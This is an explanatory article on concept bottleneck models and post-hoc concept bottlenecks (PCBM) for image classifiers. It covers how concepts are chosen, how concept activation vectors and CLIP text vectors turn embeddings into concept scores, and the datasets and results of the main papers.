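# Concept bottleneck models and post-hoc concept bottlenecks (PCBM): explaining image classifiers with sparse linear weights on concepts

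## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores the image on a fixed list of properties that people have names for, such as "stripes" or "black wings", and then computes the class from those scores. The list is the bottleneck, because the image can affect the class only through the scores. Ordinary image classifiers compute the class from pixels through many intermediate numbers that have no names, so a user who doubts an answer has little they can usefully inspect.

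The named properties are called concepts. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) uses the term for anything that ordinary language can describe. In images, this includes scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

### One image through the bottleneck

Dermatologists judge skin lesions by looking for particular visual patterns, or concepts. A blue-whitish veil over the lesion, for example, can be a sign of melanoma. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built a classifier around eight such patterns.

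Suppose such a classifier receives a photograph of a lesion. A pretrained neural network, the backbone, turns the picture into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the embedding. The bottleneck converts these unnamed numbers into eight concept scores, one for "blue-whitish veil", one for "irregular streaks" and so on, where a higher score means stronger evidence of the concept. The final step has a concept weight for every pair of concept and class. For each class, it multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products, which are the contributions of the concepts. This sum plus a constant is the class's logit, an unbounded number that is larger for likelier classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total over all classes.

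In an invented example, the lesion scores 1.2 for blue-whitish veil, 0.5 for irregular streaks and 0.6 for typical pigment network, a pattern found in harmless moles. The example leaves out the other five concepts and the constants. The weights towards "malignant" are 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the weights towards "benign" are 0, 0 and 1.0. The malignant logit is then 1.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the benign logit is 0.6, so softmax gives "malignant" a probability of about 73%. These models explain a prediction by how much each concept contributed to it, and here the veil contributed three quarters of the malignant logit. That explanation is wrong if the 1.2 measures something other than a veil, even though the arithmetic is correct.

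### From attribute classifiers to Koh's model

The two-step design goes back at least to 2009, when Kumar, Berg and colleagues (*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable features of a face, such as "smiling", "bald" or "wearing hat". The classifiers' outputs formed a vector of trait scores, and a final classifier compared two such vectors to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each attribute required at least 1,000 labelled examples. The group collected more than 125,000 confirmed labels through Amazon's crowdwork service Mechanical Turk, in about a month and for less than $5,000.

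In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) described 50 kinds of animal using 85 attributes. People had rated how strongly they associated each attribute with each animal, and these ratings linked the attributes to the classes. The system could therefore recognise an animal from its description, without any training pictures of it. Neural networks trained end to end, from pixels straight to the class, soon became more accurate than both kinds of system, and the design survived mainly in settings with few or no examples per class.

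Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought it back for deep networks and gave it its present name. They write the model as two functions, one inside the other:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

The concept predictor *g* maps an image *x* to *k* concept scores, and the class predictor *f* maps the scores to a class. One can easily turn an ordinary network into this form by resizing a layer to *k* units and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. Every training example must be a triple (*x*, *c*, *y*) of image, true concepts and true class. Koh and colleagues measure the model's task accuracy (how often the predicted class is right) and concept accuracy (how often the concept scores agree with the true concepts).

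### Three ways to train it

Training searches for the *f* and *g* that minimize a loss, a measure of error. $L_Y$ is the loss on the class, and $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept *j*. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately, each on true labels:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)});\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

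*Sequential* training fits *g* in the same way, then freezes it and fits *f* on the scores that *g* produces:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

*Joint* training fits both at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)}));\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)});\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

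λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes concept errors relative to class errors. When λ falls to zero, the concept labels no longer affect training, and the model is an ordinary classifier with a layer of *k* units that need not mean anything. As λ grows without limit, the concept labels alone determine *g*, and *f* is fit to the output of *g*, which is sequential training.

In independent training, *f* learns from perfect concept labels but receives imperfect predicted ones in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that this scheme keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but predicts less accurately because of the mismatch. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training goes further and lets the class loss reshape the concept scores, which helps task accuracy but allows leakage, where the scores carry information that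 helps predict the class but is not part of the named concepts. The amount of leakage depends on λ. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds. When they tried 0.01 on the x-rays, the learned scores drifted so far from the concepts that replacing them with the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

Most papers nonetheless report jointly trained models with "soft" scores, according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). A soft model passes a probability for each concept to the class predictor, while a hard model passes only a 0 or a 1 (Park, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2026). A third option is to pass the concept's logit, which is an unbounded number, as Koh and colleagues did in their sequential and joint bird models. The meaning of a weight of 0.8 therefore depends on which kind of score the model uses.

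The form of *f* matters as much, because explaining a prediction by its concept weights, as in the skin-lesion example, requires *f* to be linear. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, so each concept has one weight per class. For knees, they used a small three-layer network, in which the effect of one concept can depend on all the others, so no single number describes that effect.

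### Why a post-hoc version

Yuksekgonul and colleagues objected to the 2020 design on two main grounds. (They had a third complaint, that its users could correct single predictions but had no method for correcting the model as a whole.)

Training a concept bottleneck model requires a label for every concept on every training image, and few real datasets have them. The bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used is an exception, with 112 concepts labeled on each of 4,794 training images, or more than half a million labels. These labels were noisy because a single crowdworker without expert knowledge had supplied each one. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were. As a result, a label can be false for an individual photograph, for instance where a branch hides the wing.

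Concept bottleneck models were also often less accurate than networks without a bottleneck. More training does not help if the concepts lack the information needed to separate the classes. On birds, the independent model of Koh and colleagues misclassified 24% of test images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, but on knee x-rays all three bottleneck models did at least as well as the standard network. This may be because radiologists use the same x-ray concepts to assign the grade.

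To build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze a pretrained backbone and find a vector in its embedding space for each concept, using either example images or a text description. Projecting an image's embedding onto these vectors gives the concept scores. A sparse linear predictor, trained so that most of its weights are zero or close to it, then maps the scores to classes through a softmax, and its weights serve as the explanation.

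This removes most of the labelling, because the example images for a concept need not come from the training data. The eight concepts used for skin lesions, for example, came from a different dataset, Derm7pt. To address the accuracy problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a variant, PCBM-h, in which a second predictor takes the embedding as input and compensates for information the concepts miss. That predictor bypasses the bottleneck, so the concept weights no longer account for the whole prediction.

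Koh and colleagues had already found evidence against relying on a finished network for concepts. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen embeddings, to look for bird concepts in a standard network. The probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with about 3% for purpose-built bottlenecks. A network that never had to learn a concept may not represent it well. Koh and colleagues also objected that even a good probe does not show whether the concept affects the network's answer. A PCBM avoids this problem by replacing the network's final layer with a predictor that uses only the concept scores. But this makes it a new classifier on an old backbone, so its weights don't show whether the original network reached its answers in the same way.

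More methods have since adopted the post-hoc premise. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, presents a method that needs only a frozen backbone and a pool of concepts found without labels. Park still puts the cost of concept labels first among three limitations of the standard model, ahead of leakage and the assumption that concepts are independent given the image.

### PCBM and ProbCBM

Yuksekgonul and colleagues abbreviate *post-hoc* concept bottleneck models as PCBM. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) call their own probabilistic model ProbCBM and keep "PCBM" for the post-hoc one. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) lists both models under the same names.

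ProbCBM and PCBM have little in common beyond the bottleneck. Like the original 2020 model, ProbCBM needs concept labels for its training images. It represents each concept as a probability distribution, to capture uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and picks the class by distance to learned reference points. Only PCBM applies a sparse linear predictor to concept scores from a frozen network, which gives a table with one weight per concept and class.

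*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives "Probabilistic CBM" as another name for a third model, the Stochastic CBM (2024), which is different from both PCBM and ProbCBM. As Park describes it, the Stochastic CBM places a joint normal distribution over the concept logits so that concepts can depend on one another.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments on these models use a handful of image collections.

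- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. Koh and colleagues kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the majority vote.
- **OAI** (Osteoarthritis Initiative) supplies knee x-rays, 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients in the version of Koh and colleagues. The task is to grade arthritis on a four-level scale, with ten concepts such as narrowing of the joint space.
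- **CIFAR-10** and **CIFAR-100** each hold 60,000 very small photographs of everyday things, in 10 and 100 classes, without concept labels.
- **ImageNet** has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and many backbones come from training on it. In 2022 Yuksekgonul and colleagues left open whether bottlenecks built from human-chosen concepts could handle a task of this size.
- **HAM10000** contains about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted into benign and malignant.
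- **ISIC** is a separate collection of skin-lesion images from a melanoma-detection challenge. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 2,500 of them to test how well a backbone trained on HAM10000 carries over to new data.

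## Choosing the concepts

Building a bottleneck starts with a list of concepts, and this list limits every later step. Researchers have taken their lists from experts, a knowledge graph, language models or the network itself.

### Expert lists and labelled datasets

An expert list suits a task when a profession already has a vocabulary for it. A doctor can check the model's weights on the eight signs from Derm7pt against medical knowledge. The 112 attributes of CUB, which include wing shape, back pattern and eye colour, allow the same check for birds.

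Everyday photographs have no such vocabulary. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 general concepts from Broden, a collection that merges four labelled datasets and covers more than 1,190 concepts. The 170 included objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). The researchers suspected that this list was too coarse to separate the finer classes of CIFAR-100.

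These lists come with example images, and the choice of images matters as much as the choice of names. A probe dataset supplies concept labels for explaining an already trained network. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used two probe datasets to explain one network, which classified photographs from Places365, a collection covering 365 kinds of place. The probe datasets were two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

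In one experiment, a sparse linear model predicted a network's output from the true concept labels. For "hockey arena", the top concepts included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. In a second experiment, NetDissect, a method that matches single neurons to concepts, labelled 123 of the network's neurons. Sixty of them received very different labels from the two datasets, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

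Their third comparison is directly relevant to PCBMs because it used concept activation vectors (CAVs), the concept vectors that a PCBM learns from example images. For each of 32 concepts, the group learned one vector from each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average AUC above 85%. (AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than one without it.) Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The group suspects that this is because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

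Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Derm7pt and HAM10000 fit that advice fairly well, since both contain magnified images of skin lesions. Broden's photographs are a riskier match for CIFAR's tiny images.

### A knowledge graph

If the backbone is CLIP, the builder needs only a list of words, not example images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and descriptions in the same embedding space, so the text encoder can turn the word "stripes" into a concept vector.

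Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, an open database of everyday facts. For each class they collected every entry linked to it by one of five relations: hasA (a cat has whiskers), isA (a dog is a canine), partOf (a bumper is part of a truck), HasProperty and MadeOf. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes in which their models had to recognise 20 kinds of object.

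ConceptNet works well for common, one-word classes. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had to split "great white shark" into "great", "white" and "shark" to get any concepts for it. On CUB, where the classes have names like "Groove-billed Ani", accuracy was 2.19% with ConceptNet concepts and 74.31% with concepts from a language model. On four other datasets, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher with the language model's concepts.

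The quality of concepts defined only by text depends on how well CLIP has learned them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP good at natural-image concepts such as "red" and "thorns" but less reliable for specialised ones such as "blue-whitish veil".

### Asking a language model

Oikarinen and colleagues generated their own concept lists with GPT-3. For each class, they used three separate prompts to ask for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For CUB, they used only the first prompt. Each prompt included two worked examples to show the format, and they used the same examples for every dataset. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers.

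Five filters then cleaned the list. The table follows one list of 177 candidates for CIFAR-10 through them.

| Filter | A concept goes if | Removed for CIFAR-10 | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" and 2 others | 174 |
| Too close to a class | its cosine similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "cars", "truck driver" and 7 others | 164 |
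| Too close to another concept | its cosine similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a street", "the ocean" and 7 others | 154 |
| Absent from the images | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" and 4 others | 147 |
| Not learned | its trained score has a similarity below 0.45 to CLIP's scores on validation images | "a bed", "a wheel", "a house" and 2 others | 142 |

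The CLIP cut-off in the fourth filter was higher for other datasets: 0.26 for CUB and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. The group chose the thresholds mainly by trial and error. Their main CIFAR-10 model has 128 concepts rather than 142 because it used a different GPT-3 list.

The last two filters removed the concepts "legs" and "a wheel" for a dataset that contains horses and cars. They test how CLIP responds to a phrase, which is not quite the same as testing whether the thing is in the pictures. Concepts that nobody can see can also survive filtering, as "good acoustics" did in the Places365 model. CLIP may well give a concert hall a high score for that phrase, and a filter based on CLIP would then not remove it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found "warm to the touch" and "medical report" among concepts that language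 models had generated for skin lesions.

Accuracy doesn't reveal such problems. The CIFAR-10 model of Oikarinen and colleagues was 86.26% accurate with all five filters and 86.56% accurate with none. On ImageNet, removing the filter against similar concepts lowered accuracy by a point, perhaps because the solver handled the larger list less well. Removing any other single filter changed accuracy by less than 0.05 points. The explanations changed much more. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and even "bed" had a small positive weight.

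GPT-3's answers also vary between runs. A second list for ImageNet gave almost the same accuracy (71.89% against 71.95%), but the explanations for the same images used partly different concepts and weights.

A language model is therefore most useful for everyday images with specific class names and no concept labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining it with a human expert. For specialised data such as medical images, they still prefer methods that use existing labels.

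### Concepts found in the network

A list of concepts written in advance may leave out some that the network uses, or include some it cannot detect. Several newer methods therefore search the network's embeddings for concepts and name them afterwards.

Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active units. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, an embedding *a* becomes a hidden vector *h* and then a reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

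$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *h*:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The penalty keeps most units at zero for any one image. In the ImageNet autoencoder, about 39 of 8,192 units were active on average. Each unit's row in $W_D$ is a direction in embedding space and thus a candidate concept vector. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable thing.

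Discover-then-Name CBM (DN-CBM), published by Rao and colleagues in 2024, trains such an autoencoder on CLIP embeddings and uses its hidden layer as the bottleneck. *AnyBottle* tested a 4,096-unit version that DN-CBM's makers had trained once on a general image collection. The same pool of concepts can then serve many tasks, but the method requires a CLIP backbone.

The mechanistic CBM of De Santis and colleagues works with other backbones. They train its autoencoder on embeddings of the task's own training images, then remove units that rarely or never respond. To decide how many to remove, they feed the reconstructed embeddings to the original classifier and stop before its recovered performance drops by more than about 1%. After naming and merging the remaining units, they had 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. This approach suits someone who has a good task-specific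 network and wants to know which concepts it has learned.

The selective concept bottleneck models of Schrodi and colleagues (2025) use matrix factorisation instead. According to *AnyBottle*, the method crops the training images, collects the backbone's activations for the crops of each class, and applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One table holds the directions that serve as concepts, and the other records how much of each direction every crop contains. The number of concepts grows in proportion to the number of classes.

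### Naming a discovered direction

A discovered direction has no name, so DN-CBM compares it with the CLIP text embeddings of many words and uses the nearest word as its name. This takes little effort, but the nearest word can be a poor description. In examples from De Santis and colleagues, the top concepts behind a correct diagnosis of melanoma were "magnesium" and "ted".

De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which accepts images as well as text, to name each unit. They gave it ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. They chose half of the second group for their similarity to the first, so that the name would capture fine differences. The prompt ruled out class names. They then merged names whose text-encoder embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

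The group treats each name as a hypothesis about the unit. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the named concept or not, and a new concept layer learns from those labels, rather than the unit itself serving as the concept score. GPT-4.1 receives 25 images at a time in a grid, next to a second grid of images that strongly activate the unit. Naming cost about $0.02 per concept and labelling $0.14.

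The labels are far from perfect. In a test on CUB, they agreed with human labels 69.5% of the time with the reference grid and 65.9% without it. Showing one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are also noisy, so these figures are better for comparing set-ups than for judging the quality of the labels.

The first step can still produce wrong names. Some concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the mole. When the group replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, the names became more generic and more of them merged, which left 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648.

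*AnyBottle* uses an automated agent, MAIA, that can test a name by generating or editing images. It still named one direction "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet" when several of the images that activated it appeared to show a chainsaw handle. A person can catch such a mistake by looking at the images, but only if the list is short enough to check.

### Judging a set before training

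One test of a concept is whether a model can learn it. If a network is supposed to recognise a bathroom by its toilet, "toilet" should be easier to learn than "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear probes for concepts on the features of a pretrained network. They measured success with normalized average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it, and adjusts for how common each concept is.

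The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes that they are often used to explain. For birds, it was 2.3% for the CUB attributes and 65.9% for the species. In each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the five most important concepts in an existing explanation was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

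The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them while the concepts got only a linear probe. Noisy attribute labels may also lower the scores for birds. But a PCBM also computes its concepts linearly from a frozen network, so the warning still applies to it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes.

Concepts taken from the network should do better here, and De Santis and colleagues found some evidence for this. On CUB, their model's concept scores reached an average AUC of 90%, compared with 62% for a bottleneck whose concepts came from a language model. But each model was scored against its own set of machine-made labels, and an object detector produced the set for the language-model bottleneck, so part of the gap may come from the labels.

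Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a measure that needs no training. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores every concept on every image by cosine similarity, and the scores are standardized over the training data. For each image, the method keeps the 100 highest scores, turns them into probabilities $p_j$ with softmax and computes the entropy:

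$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{100} p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy is computed for each image and then averaged over all images. It is low when a few concepts score much higher than the rest and reaches its maximum, about 4.61, when all 100 score the same. A second version averages the scores within each class before computing the entropy, to test whether the concepts also suit the classes.

The group compared suitable concepts with terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. GPT-3 generated the suitable concepts, except for CUB, where the group used the dataset's human-made attributes. The table gives the first version of the measure for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

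| Dataset | SAIL, suitable | SAIL, Roman law | CLIP, suitable | CLIP, Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.479 | 4.480 |
| CUB | 4.305 | 4.491 | 4.456 | 4.422 |
| Places365 | 3.077 | 4.505 | 4.482 | 4.472 |

Tapli and colleagues' results show a clear separation between suitable and unsuitable concepts only for SAIL, although they report one across models. With CLIP, which most of these bottlenecks use, concepts from Roman law score slightly better than the suitable concepts on both CUB and Places365.

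They also tried using the measure to clean up a list in which a quarter of the entries were random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts it removed, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. This result is hard to interpret because random removal should give about 25%. The measure also gives a high score to any concept that stands out, and a list of class names would probably score very well. It therefore cannot replace the filters of Oikarinen and colleagues.

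### How many concepts to keep

*AnyBottle* begins with a pool of 8,192 autoencoder units and adds them to the bottleneck one at a time. The guide is a "teacher", an ordinary classifier with no bottleneck, trained on the same frozen backbone. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with the concepts chosen so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual *R*.
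2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that the teacher relies on but the current bottleneck does not.
3. Make a shortlist of the concepts that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the concept whose activations $c_j$ best match the residual, which is the one with the highest score $s_j = \|c_j^\top R\|_2 / \|c_j\|_2$, and retrain the predictor.

The search ends when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, several rounds bring no improvement, no useful candidates are left, or the search reaches a fixed limit. The method then keeps the set of concepts with the highest accuracy on validation images.

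This left an average of 34 concepts for Imagenette (an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet), 37 for ten dog breeds and 166 for 102 kinds of flower. Skin lesions needed 447, probably because the task is hard and its teacher was weak. On average across six image datasets, the full procedure kept 145 concepts and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy, while random selection kept 231 and was 2.1 points below it. The procedure keeps concepts that help reproduce the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher relies on a misleading cue, the bottleneck will probably include it.

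Ramaswamy and colleagues studied how many concepts people can use. They recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them ten images. Some participants received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones they saw in the image. These marks produced a score for each of four classes, and the participants had to work out which class the model had predicted. Others saw only example images for each class, without concepts.

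Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when given 8 concepts, and 56.8% when given 32. Their median time per image rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. When their marks were used to score the classes, the highest-scoring class matched the model's answer about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. People who had only seen examples were right 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds, so the concepts gave little or no advantage.

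Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths after seeing how often each length matched the model. Most of them (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have at most 32 concepts. They base this limit on the preferences of people with little knowledge of machine learning, and note that developers might accept longer explanations.

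The limit applies to the concepts in an explanation, so the full set can be much larger if the predictor uses only a few for each class. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, but each class has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

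## Turning a network's activations into concept scores

Once the concepts are chosen, the bottleneck needs a rule that turns each embedding into one number per concept. Researchers have derived this rule from example images, text, another model's labels, or a decomposition of the embedding itself.

### Concept vectors from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) as a way to find a human concept inside a trained network. The procedure has four steps:

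1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and images that do not, such as random photographs.
2. Run both groups through the frozen network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the side with the concept. This is the CAV.

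Yuksekgonul and colleagues use a linear support vector machine (SVM) for the third step, which is fitted to keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. They train it on 50 pairs of images per concept. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. On CUB, the original type of concept bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations as a PCBM to perform similarly.

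A PCBM then scores concept *i* on image *x* as

$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{c_i\cdot c_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the concept vector and $f(x)$ is the embedding (not the class predictor, which Koh and colleagues call *f*). The formula leaves out the constant in the SVM's boundary, so a score of zero does not mark the point where the SVM switches from "absent" to "present". The final predictor has constants of its own that can make up for this. But someone reading the scores should not take a positive one as a detection.

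Training returns a vector even when the "concept" images are chosen at random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images. They keep the concept only if its measured effect on the class is consistent across runs.

A CAV also learns whatever else its example images have in common. When the group ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. With a CAV for "model women", pictures of women in neckties ranked above other pictures of neckties. These were deliberate demonstrations, but a CAV for "stripes" trained mostly on pictures of zebras could learn grassland in the same way.

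### When concept vectors overlap

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scores as a projection onto the concept subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the concept vectors. The scores are coordinates in that subspace only if the concept vectors are perpendicular to one another.

Take an embedding $f = (2, 1)$ and two concept vectors, $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and $c_2 = (1, 1)$. The PCBM scores are

$$s_1 = \frac{2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0}{1} = 2, \qquad s_2 = \frac{2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1}{2} = 1.5.$$

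Yet the embedding is exactly $1\cdot c_1 + 1\cdot c_2$, so its coordinates are 1 and 1. Rebuilding it from the scores would give $2c_1 + 1.5c_2 = (3.5, 1.5)$, because both scores count the direction that the two concepts share. Least squares gives the true coordinates:

$$\beta = (CC^\top)^{-1} C f(x),$$

where the rows of *C* are the concept vectors. The matrix $CC^\top$ holds the dot products between all pairs of concepts. If the vectors are perpendicular, the products between different concepts are zero and the formula reduces to the PCBM score.

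Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that are far from perpendicular. Evidence for one concept then raises the score of the other. In the example, adding one more $c_1$ to the embedding raises the score of $c_2$ by 0.5, even though the amount of $c_2$ is unchanged.

This need not reduce accuracy. If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, one can convert the scores into coordinates and back, so a linear predictor without a sparsity penalty can make the same predictions from either. But the concept weights, and therefore the explanation, will differ.

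One remedy is to train related concepts against each other. For a "striped" vector, Kim and colleagues suggest using dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples instead of random photographs. The resulting vector represents how stripes differ from the other two patterns.

### What linear probes recover from a standard network

A concept vector can only capture information that the frozen embedding contains. In the 2020 test by Koh and colleagues, linear probes on a standard network predicted concepts less accurately than networks trained with a concept bottleneck, on both x-rays and bird images.

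| Dataset | Measure | Linear probe | Trained bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Concept error (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| CUB | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| OAI | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| OAI | Correlation with true values (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The F1 score does not count correct reports that a concept is absent, which is useful because most bird attributes are absent from most images. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error. The group had standardized the x-ray concepts, so always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1.

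On the x-rays, they probed the network at many depths and reported the best result, which came from the last convolutional block. On CUB they probed only the fully connected layer, so earlier layers may have held more concept information. They also tried a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own interpretable features, but its RMSE on the x-rays was 0.68 too.

The bottlenecks had an advantage because their concept labels were used to train the whole network, not just one linear layer. The result is still a good reason to test concept vectors on labelled images before trusting the scores.

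It is less clear how far the numbers apply to newer backbones such as CLIP. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, each for a single task, but CLIP learns from captions, which mention many more things than a single task requires.

Newer backbones are better at recognising classes. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that a linear probe for CUB species reaches 72.1% accuracy on CLIP's ResNet-50 and 84.5% on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. But a backbone that is better for classifying species may still represent wing colour poorly.

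### Concept vectors from text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learns from pairs of images and captions. As Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describe the training, each step takes a batch of *N* pairs and asks the model to match every image to its own caption. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image *i* and $y_j$ for that of caption *j*, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

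A second loss matches captions to images in the same way, and CLIP's training minimizes the average of the two. All embeddings have length 1, so the dot products are cosine similarities. The temperature τ ends up at 1/100, so a caption whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as likely.

The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so training does not set a level of similarity that means a concept is present.

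A PCBM with CLIP's text vectors uses the same score formula as one with CAVs. On CIFAR-100, switching from CAVs to text vectors raised the accuracy of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' PCBM from 52% to 60%. The number of concepts also rose from 170 to 527, which may explain the gain.

CLIP's images and texts share one embedding space but occupy separate regions of it, which is known as the modality gap. Using 5,000 captioned images and embeddings scaled to length 1, Liang and colleagues found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. They attribute the gap to the two encoders, whose embeddings occupy different narrow regions before training, and to the loss, which then keeps them apart. The cause is still disputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments that rule out the starting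 conditions as an explanation.

The gap does limited harm to a PCBM. For any one image, the component that all text vectors share adds the same amount to every concept score, which makes the size of a score hard to interpret but does not change the order of the scores.

Closing the gap is not a reliable fix. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), a linear correction steadily brought the two averages together, but CLIP's accuracy eventually fell. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that subtracting the averages left the two distributions almost as far apart as before.

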